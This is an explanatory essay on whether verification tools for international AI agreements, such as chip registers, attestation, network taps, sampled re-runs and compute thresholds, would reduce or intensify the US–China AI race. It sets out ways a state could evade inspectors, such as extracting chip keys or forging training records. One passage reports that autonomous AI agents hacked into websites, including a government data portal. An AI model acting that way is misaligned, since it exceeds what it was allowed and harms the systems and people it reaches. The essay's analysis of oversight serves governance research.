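# Do verification and monitoring tools for AI development make the world safer or the AI race worse?

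## What is being verified, and why its effect is disputed

Verification of AI development means checking whether the companies and states that build advanced AI follow rules about how they build it. A rule might limit the size of a system, require safety tests before development continues, or order a halt. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement with each other on such rules, and many of the tools for checking compliance are still proposals. Some people expect good tools to let rivals slow down together, while others expect them to leak secrets, intensify competition and give too much power to whoever runs them.

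### Training, compute and the race

A modern AI system contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the system by running data through it and changing the weights slightly at each step to improve the output. The finished weights are the valuable part, because anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the system without repeating the training. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

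Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, or in chips and time, and a multiplication connects the two. Take an invented data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which run at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

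A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, this data centre could cross it in about 29 days. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of time can therefore calculate the most compute the owner could have used for training. But they cannot tell from those figures whether the chips were used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions during the 90 days.

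*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares compute with uranium, the material that nuclear inspectors track. Compute is traceable and countable, and it comes from a small number of suppliers. The paper also acknowledges where the comparison fails. Inspectors at a nuclear site can measure how far the operators have enriched the uranium, and weapons need a much higher level than power stations do. Computations leave no such physical trace. Nuclear inspectors can also plan their visits around a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb. Nobody can yet predict improvements in AI well enough to do a similar calculation. This matters because arms-control specialists would want to know the detection lag of any AI agreement, which is the time between one party's action, such as stopping or restarting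 a training run, and its rival learning of it. There is no settled method for working out whether a lag of some weeks would be tolerable or far too long.

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain from being ahead and may give up safety for speed. Safety testing takes time, so a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to do less of it. Politicians also use the word "race". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has described a win over China as what counts most in this contest.

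### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about AI development, with or without the developer's consent. Examples include satellite photographs of new data centres, company filings with regulators, informants' reports and logs kept on chips. Verification means using monitoring to judge whether a party is keeping a stated rule or promise. A state can monitor a rival without any agreement, but it has nothing to verify until the rival has made a promise specific enough for a breach to be recognisable.

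The same information can be used for different purposes. A photograph that helps a treaty office confirm that a site is idle also helps a military planner who wants to know where the site is. Much of the dispute over verification comes from this. Supporters have the treaty office in mind, and critics point out that governments have military planners too.

### Who watches whom

When one state monitors a rival, no court or police force has authority over both. The monitored state has strong reasons to hide what it is doing. If the monitoring state finds a breach, its choices are to protest, impose economic penalties, use force, or drop its own restraint. It can also use anything else it learns against its rival.

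A government that monitors its own companies can use the law to demand records, withhold licences and fine offenders, and a company cannot easily refuse. The worry is more that the government will misuse the information than that a foreign army will. The government might favour some firms, take control of the technology itself, or extend the surveillance to people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

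A third party can also monitor on behalf of others. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, and an outside evaluator working inside an AI company would do something similar on a smaller scale. A third party can see a great deal while sharing very little of it. For example, it might tell a rival state that a company had kept to a limit without revealing how the company's system works. But everyone who relies on it has to trust that it is competent and independent.

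Real policies often involve more than one of these relations. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, would require makers of advanced American chips to equip them with a way of verifying their location. The requirement formally applies to American products, but its purpose is to stop smuggling, so in practice the US government would be monitoring its own industry to limit a rival. The rules that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 are similar. They restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Enforcing the restriction on renting requires someone to know who the customers are.

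### What the watcher learns

Monitoring can reveal four different things, and they have different effects on the party that receives them.

| What monitoring reveals | Example | What the receiver might do |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A rival stopped a training run on the agreed date | Stop as well, or protest if the run continued |
| Relative capability | The rival's best system is some months behind | Slow down and test more, or hurry to keep the lead |
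| Secrets | Training methods, security weaknesses or the weights | Copy the system or break into it |
| Targets | The position of a data centre and its power supply | Sabotage or bomb it |

Verification strictly needs only information about actions, but collecting it tends to reveal other information too. Suppose two states agree to keep every training run below a threshold and let inspectors into each other's data centres. The inspectors must count the chips to work out the most computing the host could do, and that count is also a fair measure of the host's strength. To find out what the chips have been doing, they may ask to see code or records, which contain the host's methods. They also learn which building matters and where its cables run. Specialists use the term "transparency-security trade-off" for the problem that access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal exploitable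 secrets.

The harm from inspections exposing sensitive information depends on what is exposed. A very large data centre is hard to conceal from satellites, so an inspector would reveal little about its location that a rival's air force doesn't already know. Losing a model's weights would be more damaging, since a thief who gets them has most of what the owner paid for.

Knowledge of relative capability is the hardest of the four to judge, because it can make cooperation more or less likely. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution interviewed by AFP for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought Trump's confidence in an American lead gave him more leeway to approve talks on AI. If Chan is right, believing that the US was ahead made the American side more willing to cooperate. The same belief might well make the side that is behind less willing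 to accept a limit that would keep it behind.

### The case for checking and the case against

When Vice President JD Vance was asked in a 2025 interview whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse build their argument on this answer and call the problem the assurance dilemma. The worst harms from AI, such as large cyber or biological attacks, would cross borders, so each rival has an interest in the other's caution. Each might accept a limit if the other did too, but neither wants to be the only one bound. As long as neither can see whether the other is complying, both continue, even if both would prefer to stop. Evidence of compliance that a cheat could not forge would remove this obstacle without requiring the two governments to trust each other.

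This reasoning applies to rivals who want restraint but lack assurance, not to a government that simply wants to win. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse allow for this, since they say only that the dilemma could become the main obstacle if the risks grow more salient. Ammann also helped design one of the tools that the essay recommends, a guard processor that would sit beside an AI chip and block forbidden computations. Their confidence that engineers can build it is a designer's forecast, and no working AI agreement supports it.

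Someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect verification to do harm. If a state opens its laboratories to prove that it is keeping a promise, the inspectors could take home a training method that closes the gap between the two sides, making the race tighter even though the promise was kept. An inspection that works as intended could also show the weaker side that it trails by only a few months, and its leaders may then conclude that one hurried effort would put them in front. The objection about power concerns the verification system itself. Whoever controls the rules of a system that can stop any large AI computation in the world could use them to shut out competitors or entrench a government.

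Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse address the worries about secrets and control. They accept that owners may refuse chips that "call home" with details of their work, so they propose that each chip check locally whether the rules are being followed. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but concede that these still take too much computation for all but narrow uses in AI. To prevent control by one country, they propose an open design that anyone may examine and updates that take effect only when a quorum of parties agrees. Doubt remains, and one reader expressed it well in a comment beneath the essay: "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" They say much less about the possibility that an accurate view of who is ahead could itself speed up the race.

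The disagreement is partly about whether a tool can be engineered to show whether a side is complying without revealing anything else, and partly about motive. A modest leak may be worth accepting if both sides want a limit, but if one side only wants an advantage, the other may get nothing except the leak.

### Why the question is live

In July 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had already discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, and their governments were planning a September dialogue on AI, the first between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and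 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during trade consultations on 20–23 September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Bessent said that Washington wanted more transparency between the two powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a further exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kinds of incident and notice were meant.

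Bessent gave a fuller description in November. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, quotes him as saying that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. This self-reporting falls short of verification because it gives the other side no means of checking the information.

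The gap could matter in a crisis. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. But he found it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. Records of what the agents had done might be more convincing than a caller's word, but they might also show a rival how the system works and where its defences failed.

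VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational by mid-November and that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they announced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. Neither side appears to have announced in the days after the summit that the channel had opened.

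The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained this ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An inspector could not judge compliance without those definitions, and even with them would need to see inside military command systems, which are among the last things either state would show the other.

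It is also uncertain how much restraint the two governments want. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and The Straits Times reports Bessent's argument that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chan considered an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Vance's 2025 reply is some evidence that Washington is reluctant partly because it doubts China. The November 2026 statements suggest that it also simply wants to stay ahead, which better verification tools would not change.

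## How AI development can be monitored

Suppose the United States and China agree that anyone who carries out a training run of more than 10^25 operations must declare it. This rule is mild because it only requires a report. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go further and restrict the scale of training. MIRI holds that building very powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. The checking would be similar under either rule, because someone has to find out whether anyone carried out a large run without declaring it.

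No rival states have yet tried to check such a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also a MIRI publication, judged that the vast majority of the methods it surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, checking rules on data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort.

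### From declaration to verdict

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that owners declare which large clusters of AI chips they have and what they use them for. This working paper from RAND, an American research institute, had not been peer reviewed when it was released. The declarations of use would include model weights, training data, code and intermediate results. No company would hand these to a rival, so they would go into a secured computer that outputs only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". The EU, the US and China already have schemes under which developers report on their own systems, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

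Under the declaration rule, inspectors would have four questions to answer:

1. Did the declared work take place as the owner described it?
2. Did any run that the owner describes as small really exceed 10^25 operations?
3. Did the owner use the declared chips for anything else?
4. Does the owner have chips that it did not declare?

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will exploit the question inspectors are least able to answer, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, perfect records from every declared data centre are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

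The comparison itself is mostly bookkeeping. The invented data centre's 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days over 90 days, and a run at the threshold of 10^25 operations needs about 290,000 of them. Suppose the owner declares no run above the threshold and says that it used 650,000 chip-days to answer customers' questions and 200,000 to train small models, while the chips stood idle for the other 50,000. If the inspectors confirm 800,000 chip-days, the remaining 100,000 could have supplied about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold, so this site alone cannot have hosted an undeclared run above it. If they could confirm only 500,000, the remaining 400,000 would be enough for such a run, and the inspectors could not rule one out, though they would have no proof that it took place.

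Specialists call this compute accounting. The sum has to cover all of an owner's sites, because developers can spread one training run over several data centres. Three sites with 100,000 unexplained chip-days each would together have just enough for the run. Inspectors would also want a safety margin, since a cheat who ran the chips at 60 per cent of peak speed instead of 40 would need only about 190,000 chip-days.

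Some results will be ambiguous. A mismatched record might result from cheating, a memory fault or a mistake in the inspectors' own software. In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the parties treated every fault as a deliberate breach. But if they dismiss faults, a cheat can blame a malfunction. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, by first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site, then demanding more intrusive checks there, and only then requiring a pause or imposing a partial penalty.

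### Six layers of evidence

The RAND paper sorts the possible evidence into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions by itself, so the layers back each other up. If three layers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, a violation would escape all three one time in eight. But nobody knows the real chances, and they may not be independent, because a government that can silence its engineers may also be good at tampering with sensors.

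In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group the approaches differently, as oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Roughly, inspectors and whistleblowers provide oversight, cryptography provides proof, and the infrastructure is equipment in chips and data centres. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

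| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Photographs, heat, electricity use | Suspect sites | Low; needs no consent | Available now |
| Chip inventory | Sales records, identity numbers, spot checks | Who holds how many chips | Moderate | Feasible for new chips; older ones are hard to trace |
| On-site inspection | Physical access | Chip counts, signs of tampering | High | Available now, if the host agrees |
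| Location by signal delay | A signed reply and its timing | A maximum distance | Low | Needs chips that protect their keys better |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Reports of hidden work | Moderate | Available now; reliability unknown |
| Attestation | A chip's record of its code and data | A signed statement of what ran | Low, if the chip is secure | Early versions exist; a state could probably break them |
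| Network taps | Traffic into and out of a group of chips | Fingerprints of the traffic | High to install, but little leaves the site | Pilot stage |
| Re-running samples | Recorded inputs, outputs and settings | Match or mismatch | High; private data enter a sealed computer | Pilot stage |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Private data and a stated computation | Proof that the result is correct | Lowest | Demonstrated on small models; expensive |

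### Finding the chips

Satellite and aerial photographs can reveal a large data centre without the owner's consent, and infrared images show the heat it gives off. Heavy electricity use can be another clue, though many other industries use a lot of power. These methods can't show what the chips are doing, but they can identify places to inspect. Baker and colleagues count satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because an owner could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Hiding a data centre is also risky. Few companies know how to build one underwater, for example, and the staff of the company hired could report the project.

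Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. Because so few companies supply the chips, inspectors could register each one at the factory, record who buys it, and visit random samples to confirm that the chips are at their registered locations. These checks would continue until the owner destroys the chips.

The register would have to be nearly complete. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days needs only about 3,200 chips roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so losing track of 0.2 per cent of one year's output could leave enough chips for a hidden run. A higher threshold would make the inspectors' job easier, but the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, which favours a lower one.

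Governments have difficulty even with the simpler task of tracking chip exports. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, was struggling with its existing checks in July 2026 because of a small budget and outdated technology, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the bureau for 2027 would not fully fix these problems. A treaty register would have to cover both exported chips and those that never cross a border.

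Inspectors on site can count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras that record whether anyone moves equipment. They can also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments let inspectors in.

It is less clear how much inspectors would learn about the work itself. According to the AI Frontiers opinion article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors with digital records, physical access and the right to question staff could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved run unnoticed. They would have to rely mostly on the digital records because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

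A chip can also help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 2,000 km

there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably a good deal closer, because cables bend and equipment takes time to respond. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A server in Singapore that received this reply could rule out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away, but it couldn't rule out Malaysia or Indonesia. Replies to several servers in different places would narrow the area.

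The calculation assumes that the whole signal went through fibre. Radio waves travel through air about 50% faster, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km. It also assumes that the key is still inside the chip, which Scher and Thiergart see as the main security problem. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then reply for a chip in Shenzhen. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, current chips aren't protected well enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. If the key is safe, the method is much less intrusive than a visit, because it can reveal only a chip's general location.

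### Asking the people who do the work

Large AI projects involve a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice something odd, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff.

A whistleblower programme could let employees see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence, so that someone who had worked on a large run would notice if it was missing. If every employee met an inspector regularly, the employer would find it harder to stop anyone from talking or to work out who had talked. Rewards and anonymous reporting might also help. Inspectors could also ask staff a narrow list of agreed questions and compare the answers, since a large group finds it hard to keep a false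 story consistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the RAND researchers decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's cooperation. Their findings are harder to use in public, because an agency may be unwilling to show a third country how it got them. Smaller states might still get some reassurance from the rivalry between the United States and China, because each has strong reasons to look for the other's violations.

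This evidence is the most practical to gather at short notice because it needs no new technology. It also protects the technical tools, because sabotaging a sensor or altering a chip design usually requires accomplices. But a government could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal and closely watched team, which can be smaller still as AI systems take over more engineering.

### Checking what the chips did

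The most direct record would come from the chip. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with the chip's secret key. This would produce an attestation, a tamper-evident statement of what the chip has done, such as a certificate that it trained a particular model with particular code and data. Inspectors could add up the operations from these certificates and compare the total with the owner's declaration. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a program they have both examined on their encrypted data, so each can rely on the result without seeing the other's data.

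Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But this kind of hardware has a poor record against attackers. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's products in this area.

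The problem is worse between rival states, because the inspected state may control the factory and the building as well as the chip. Manufacturers also usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Many researchers want to put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. Power meters are the simplest kind. If the owner says a rack stood idle but it drew as much power as a busy one, the declaration is wrong. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from answering customers when a capable state is trying to disguise one as the other. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, whereas sending a text answer takes very little. Inspectors could let 128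 chips communicate quickly with one another but restrict the cable that leaves the group. The group could then still serve customers but would be of little use in a large distributed training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would never have to see any code.

Network taps collect more detail. Cankaya describes how a system of taps might follow a customer's question from the cable to a verdict:

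1. The tap copies the data that enter and leave a group of chips and calculates a hash of each batch. A hash is a short fingerprint: the same data always produce the same one, any change produces a different one, and nobody can work back from it to the data.
2. The hashes go to the inspecting side, while the data stay with the owner. The owner sees the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure that the tap is not sending out anything else.
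3. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data, along with the model and its settings, into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the calculation. The machine that repeats it never receives the owner's claimed answer, so it can't simply copy it.
5. At least three separately built clusters do this, one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party trusts. The result leaves the room only if they agree.

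An owner that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, someone has to investigate whether the cause was a lie or a technical fault.

This design suits customer service better than training. A tap at the edge of a few hundred chips can capture questions and answers cheaply, but a training run sends far more data between chips inside the cluster. To check a declared training run, inspectors would need a boundary around the whole cluster or much faster taps inside it. The tool can still help inspectors apply the declaration rule. In the invented data centre, the owner claims 650,000 chip-days of customer service, and each chip-day that inspectors confirm is one that could not have been used for an undeclared run.

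### Re-running a sample

Two honest runs of the same calculation may differ in their last digits, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips or software may add them in a different order. Cankaya argues that an owner can make exact repetition possible without slowing its work by recording the hardware type, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together. He has demonstrated exact repetition on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but his software is not yet fast. Another method, DiFR, does not need an exact match and tests whether the differences are too large to come from rounding. A cheat may also be able to forge a record of a training run that never took place and have it pass when inspectors repeat parts of it. Researchers are still working on tests for such forgeries.

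Inspectors don't have to repeat everything. Suppose the owner's records consist of many segments of work. The inspectors re-run 1 per cent of them at random, and 300 segments broke the rule. Each of those 300 has a 99 per cent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that the inspectors pick each segment independently, that the owner can't predict which they will pick, that the records are complete, and that re-running a bad segment always exposes it. The chance of detection would fall to 78 per cent if re-running exposed a bad segment only half the time, or to 26 per cent if the owner had instead needed only 30 bad segments. Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations but not small ones, which suits a rule about very large training runs reasonably well.

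The more segments inspectors re-run, the more false alarms they should expect. With a million segments, they would re-run about 10,000. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to match because of some fault, they would have about ten false alarms to explain.

With a zero-knowledge proof, an owner could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing its data to any inspector's computer. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse thought such proofs required too much computation for most uses, and the figures Cankaya collects show why. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). An older system, ZKML, needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million parameters.

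Cankaya thinks that sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable. He calculates that an owner with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of the proofs were correct, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's answers broke the rule. He expects each proof to take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but this assumes that a trend in small models continues. Most such proof systems also require the owner to reveal the model's basic design.

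Interest in cryptographic records extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true for small computations. But the declaration rule requires evidence that nothing else happened, which is harder to provide because a proof about one computation does not cover chips that took no part in it. An owner could honestly prove thousands of answers and still carry out a secret run in another building. Proofs would have to be combined with a reliable count of the chips and their working time.

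### Prototypes

Two companies are now testing some of these tools on real hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on memory wipes, in which inspectors would fill a machine's memory with random data to show that nothing else remains there. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded "red team" is trying to defeat it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the designers, though a research cluster is much easier to guard than a rival state's data centres. Amodo's announcement gives no error rates or costs for either project.

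Most cost figures for a full monitoring system are targets. Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He wants the equipment to take weeks or months to install and to use parts that manufacturers already sell. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but would leave more computing time unexplained.

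In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably take less than two years to design and test one version of the guard processor that Ammann helped to develop, and could then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, the projects Amodo describes are still pilots. If the declaration rule came into force next month, inspectors could count chips, install cameras and interview staff, but they would have no proven way to confirm most of the 650,000 chip-days in the example. Scher and Thiergart believe that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but the host would then have to let foreign inspectors much closer to its secrets than a finished system would require.

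## What monitoring misses and what it drives elsewhere

Even if engineers finished these tools and inspectors could account for every chip-day in every data centre, a developer might still build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^25 operations. The inspectors would correctly report that it had followed the rule. A rival government that took the report as evidence of safety would have false assurance, meaning confidence that a danger is under control when the evidence shows only compliance. If that government relaxed its own precautions in response, it could be worse off than with no report.

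Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their six layers do not solve this. Even if inspectors can prove that a run stayed below a limit, someone still has to work out whether the limit addresses the original worry. Monitoring can also change what people build, because a rule that applies to one kind of chip gives a rival a reason to use another.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Governments count training operations because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because counting is practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring training compute and that a developer can estimate it before building the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers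 to report training runs above 10^26.

The California report nevertheless advises against using training compute alone. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute. Training compute also doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, which affects how much harm it can do. Even Scher and Thiergart, who built much of their verification plan around a compute threshold, say only that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a split among researchers. One group favours well-designed compute thresholds, another would avoid them, and a third would accept them in combination with closer measures of risk.

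### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as researchers find better designs and training methods, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a run at one-tenth of the threshold reaches the capability that the threshold originally marked after

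t = log 10 / log r years

With a threefold fall each year, this takes about 2.1 years. With a sixfold fall, it takes about 1.3.

At that point a run of 10^24 operations would do what once took 10^25. The hypothetical data centre, with its 10,000 chips, could finish one in about three days, and the owner would not have to declare it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) distinguishes this from hiding a cluster or splitting a run between sites. In those cases inspectors miss something, whereas here they may see everything and find no breach.

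Nobody knows the rate of improvement well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, gives the range across several studies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct method, based on how much less compute later models needed to reach similar capability.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until one-tenth is enough |
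|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 3.3 to 1.3 years |
| Barnett's range | 3 to 60 times | 2.1 years to 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 1 year |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, full range | 2 to 400 times | 3.3 years to 5 months |

The last two rows deserve the least weight because the paper describes this method as quite unreliable and short of data. But even the narrowest range in the table leaves a two-year uncertainty about when a threshold will be out of date by a factor of ten.

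*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may have come from growing compute budgets rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. It estimates, partly by extrapolation, that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could be due to two changes, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes brought larger gains in larger training runs. If this is right, small runs have improved less than the headline rates suggest, and a cap that stopped compute budgets from growing would probably also slow efficiency gains.

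A fixed cap would still slow developers down. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also triples each year and the two effects multiply, developers gain a factor of 15 a year. Under a cap they would gain only a factor of three, and would need about two and a half years to make the progress that used to take one. A rule that only requires developers to declare their training runs would not slow them down, because they could keep making the runs larger.

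### Capability that comes after training

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or by adding software that gives it tools and a memory. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU and US thresholds and emerging British practice, and found that none attached any obligation to inference, the running of a trained model.

This weakens the example's compute accounting, which treated chips confirmed to be serving customers as harmless. Some of the "customers" might be the developer's own AI systems, working on better training methods. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve efficiency through inference alone. Chips that inspectors had correctly marked as compliant would then help make the threshold obsolete.

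Extending the rule to inference would be much harder than watching for large training runs. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett notes that this might be less of a problem if reaching a dangerous level takes a great deal of inference, because developers may then have to do it in large data centres that inspectors already monitor.

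Ansari rated 20 tools for governing inference and found that 15 already had some commercial technology behind them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. Monitoring people's individual questions to a model would also intrude on their privacy far more than measuring a training run does.

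### Lowering the threshold

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as a practical but indirect measure and proposes letting regulators revise them quickly. Daley similarly treats training compute as a near-term warning indicator and expects that inspectors will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

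Each reduction makes the search for hidden chips harder. This table shows roughly how many chips as fast as an H100 would be enough for a 90-day run at the threshold, if regulators lowered it exactly in line with efficiency:

| Years after the rule begins | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,070 | 530 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 |

A register could miss 1,000 chips without much harm in the first year, but not in the third. Inspectors would also have to enter many smaller sites that have nothing to do with frontier AI. In Barnett's extreme case, where one consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model, control through compute fails altogether.

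Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient and have inspectors interview researchers. He expects these restrictions to be hard to verify. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its secret research programmes, and inspectors will learn less from interviews if AI systems do most of the research.

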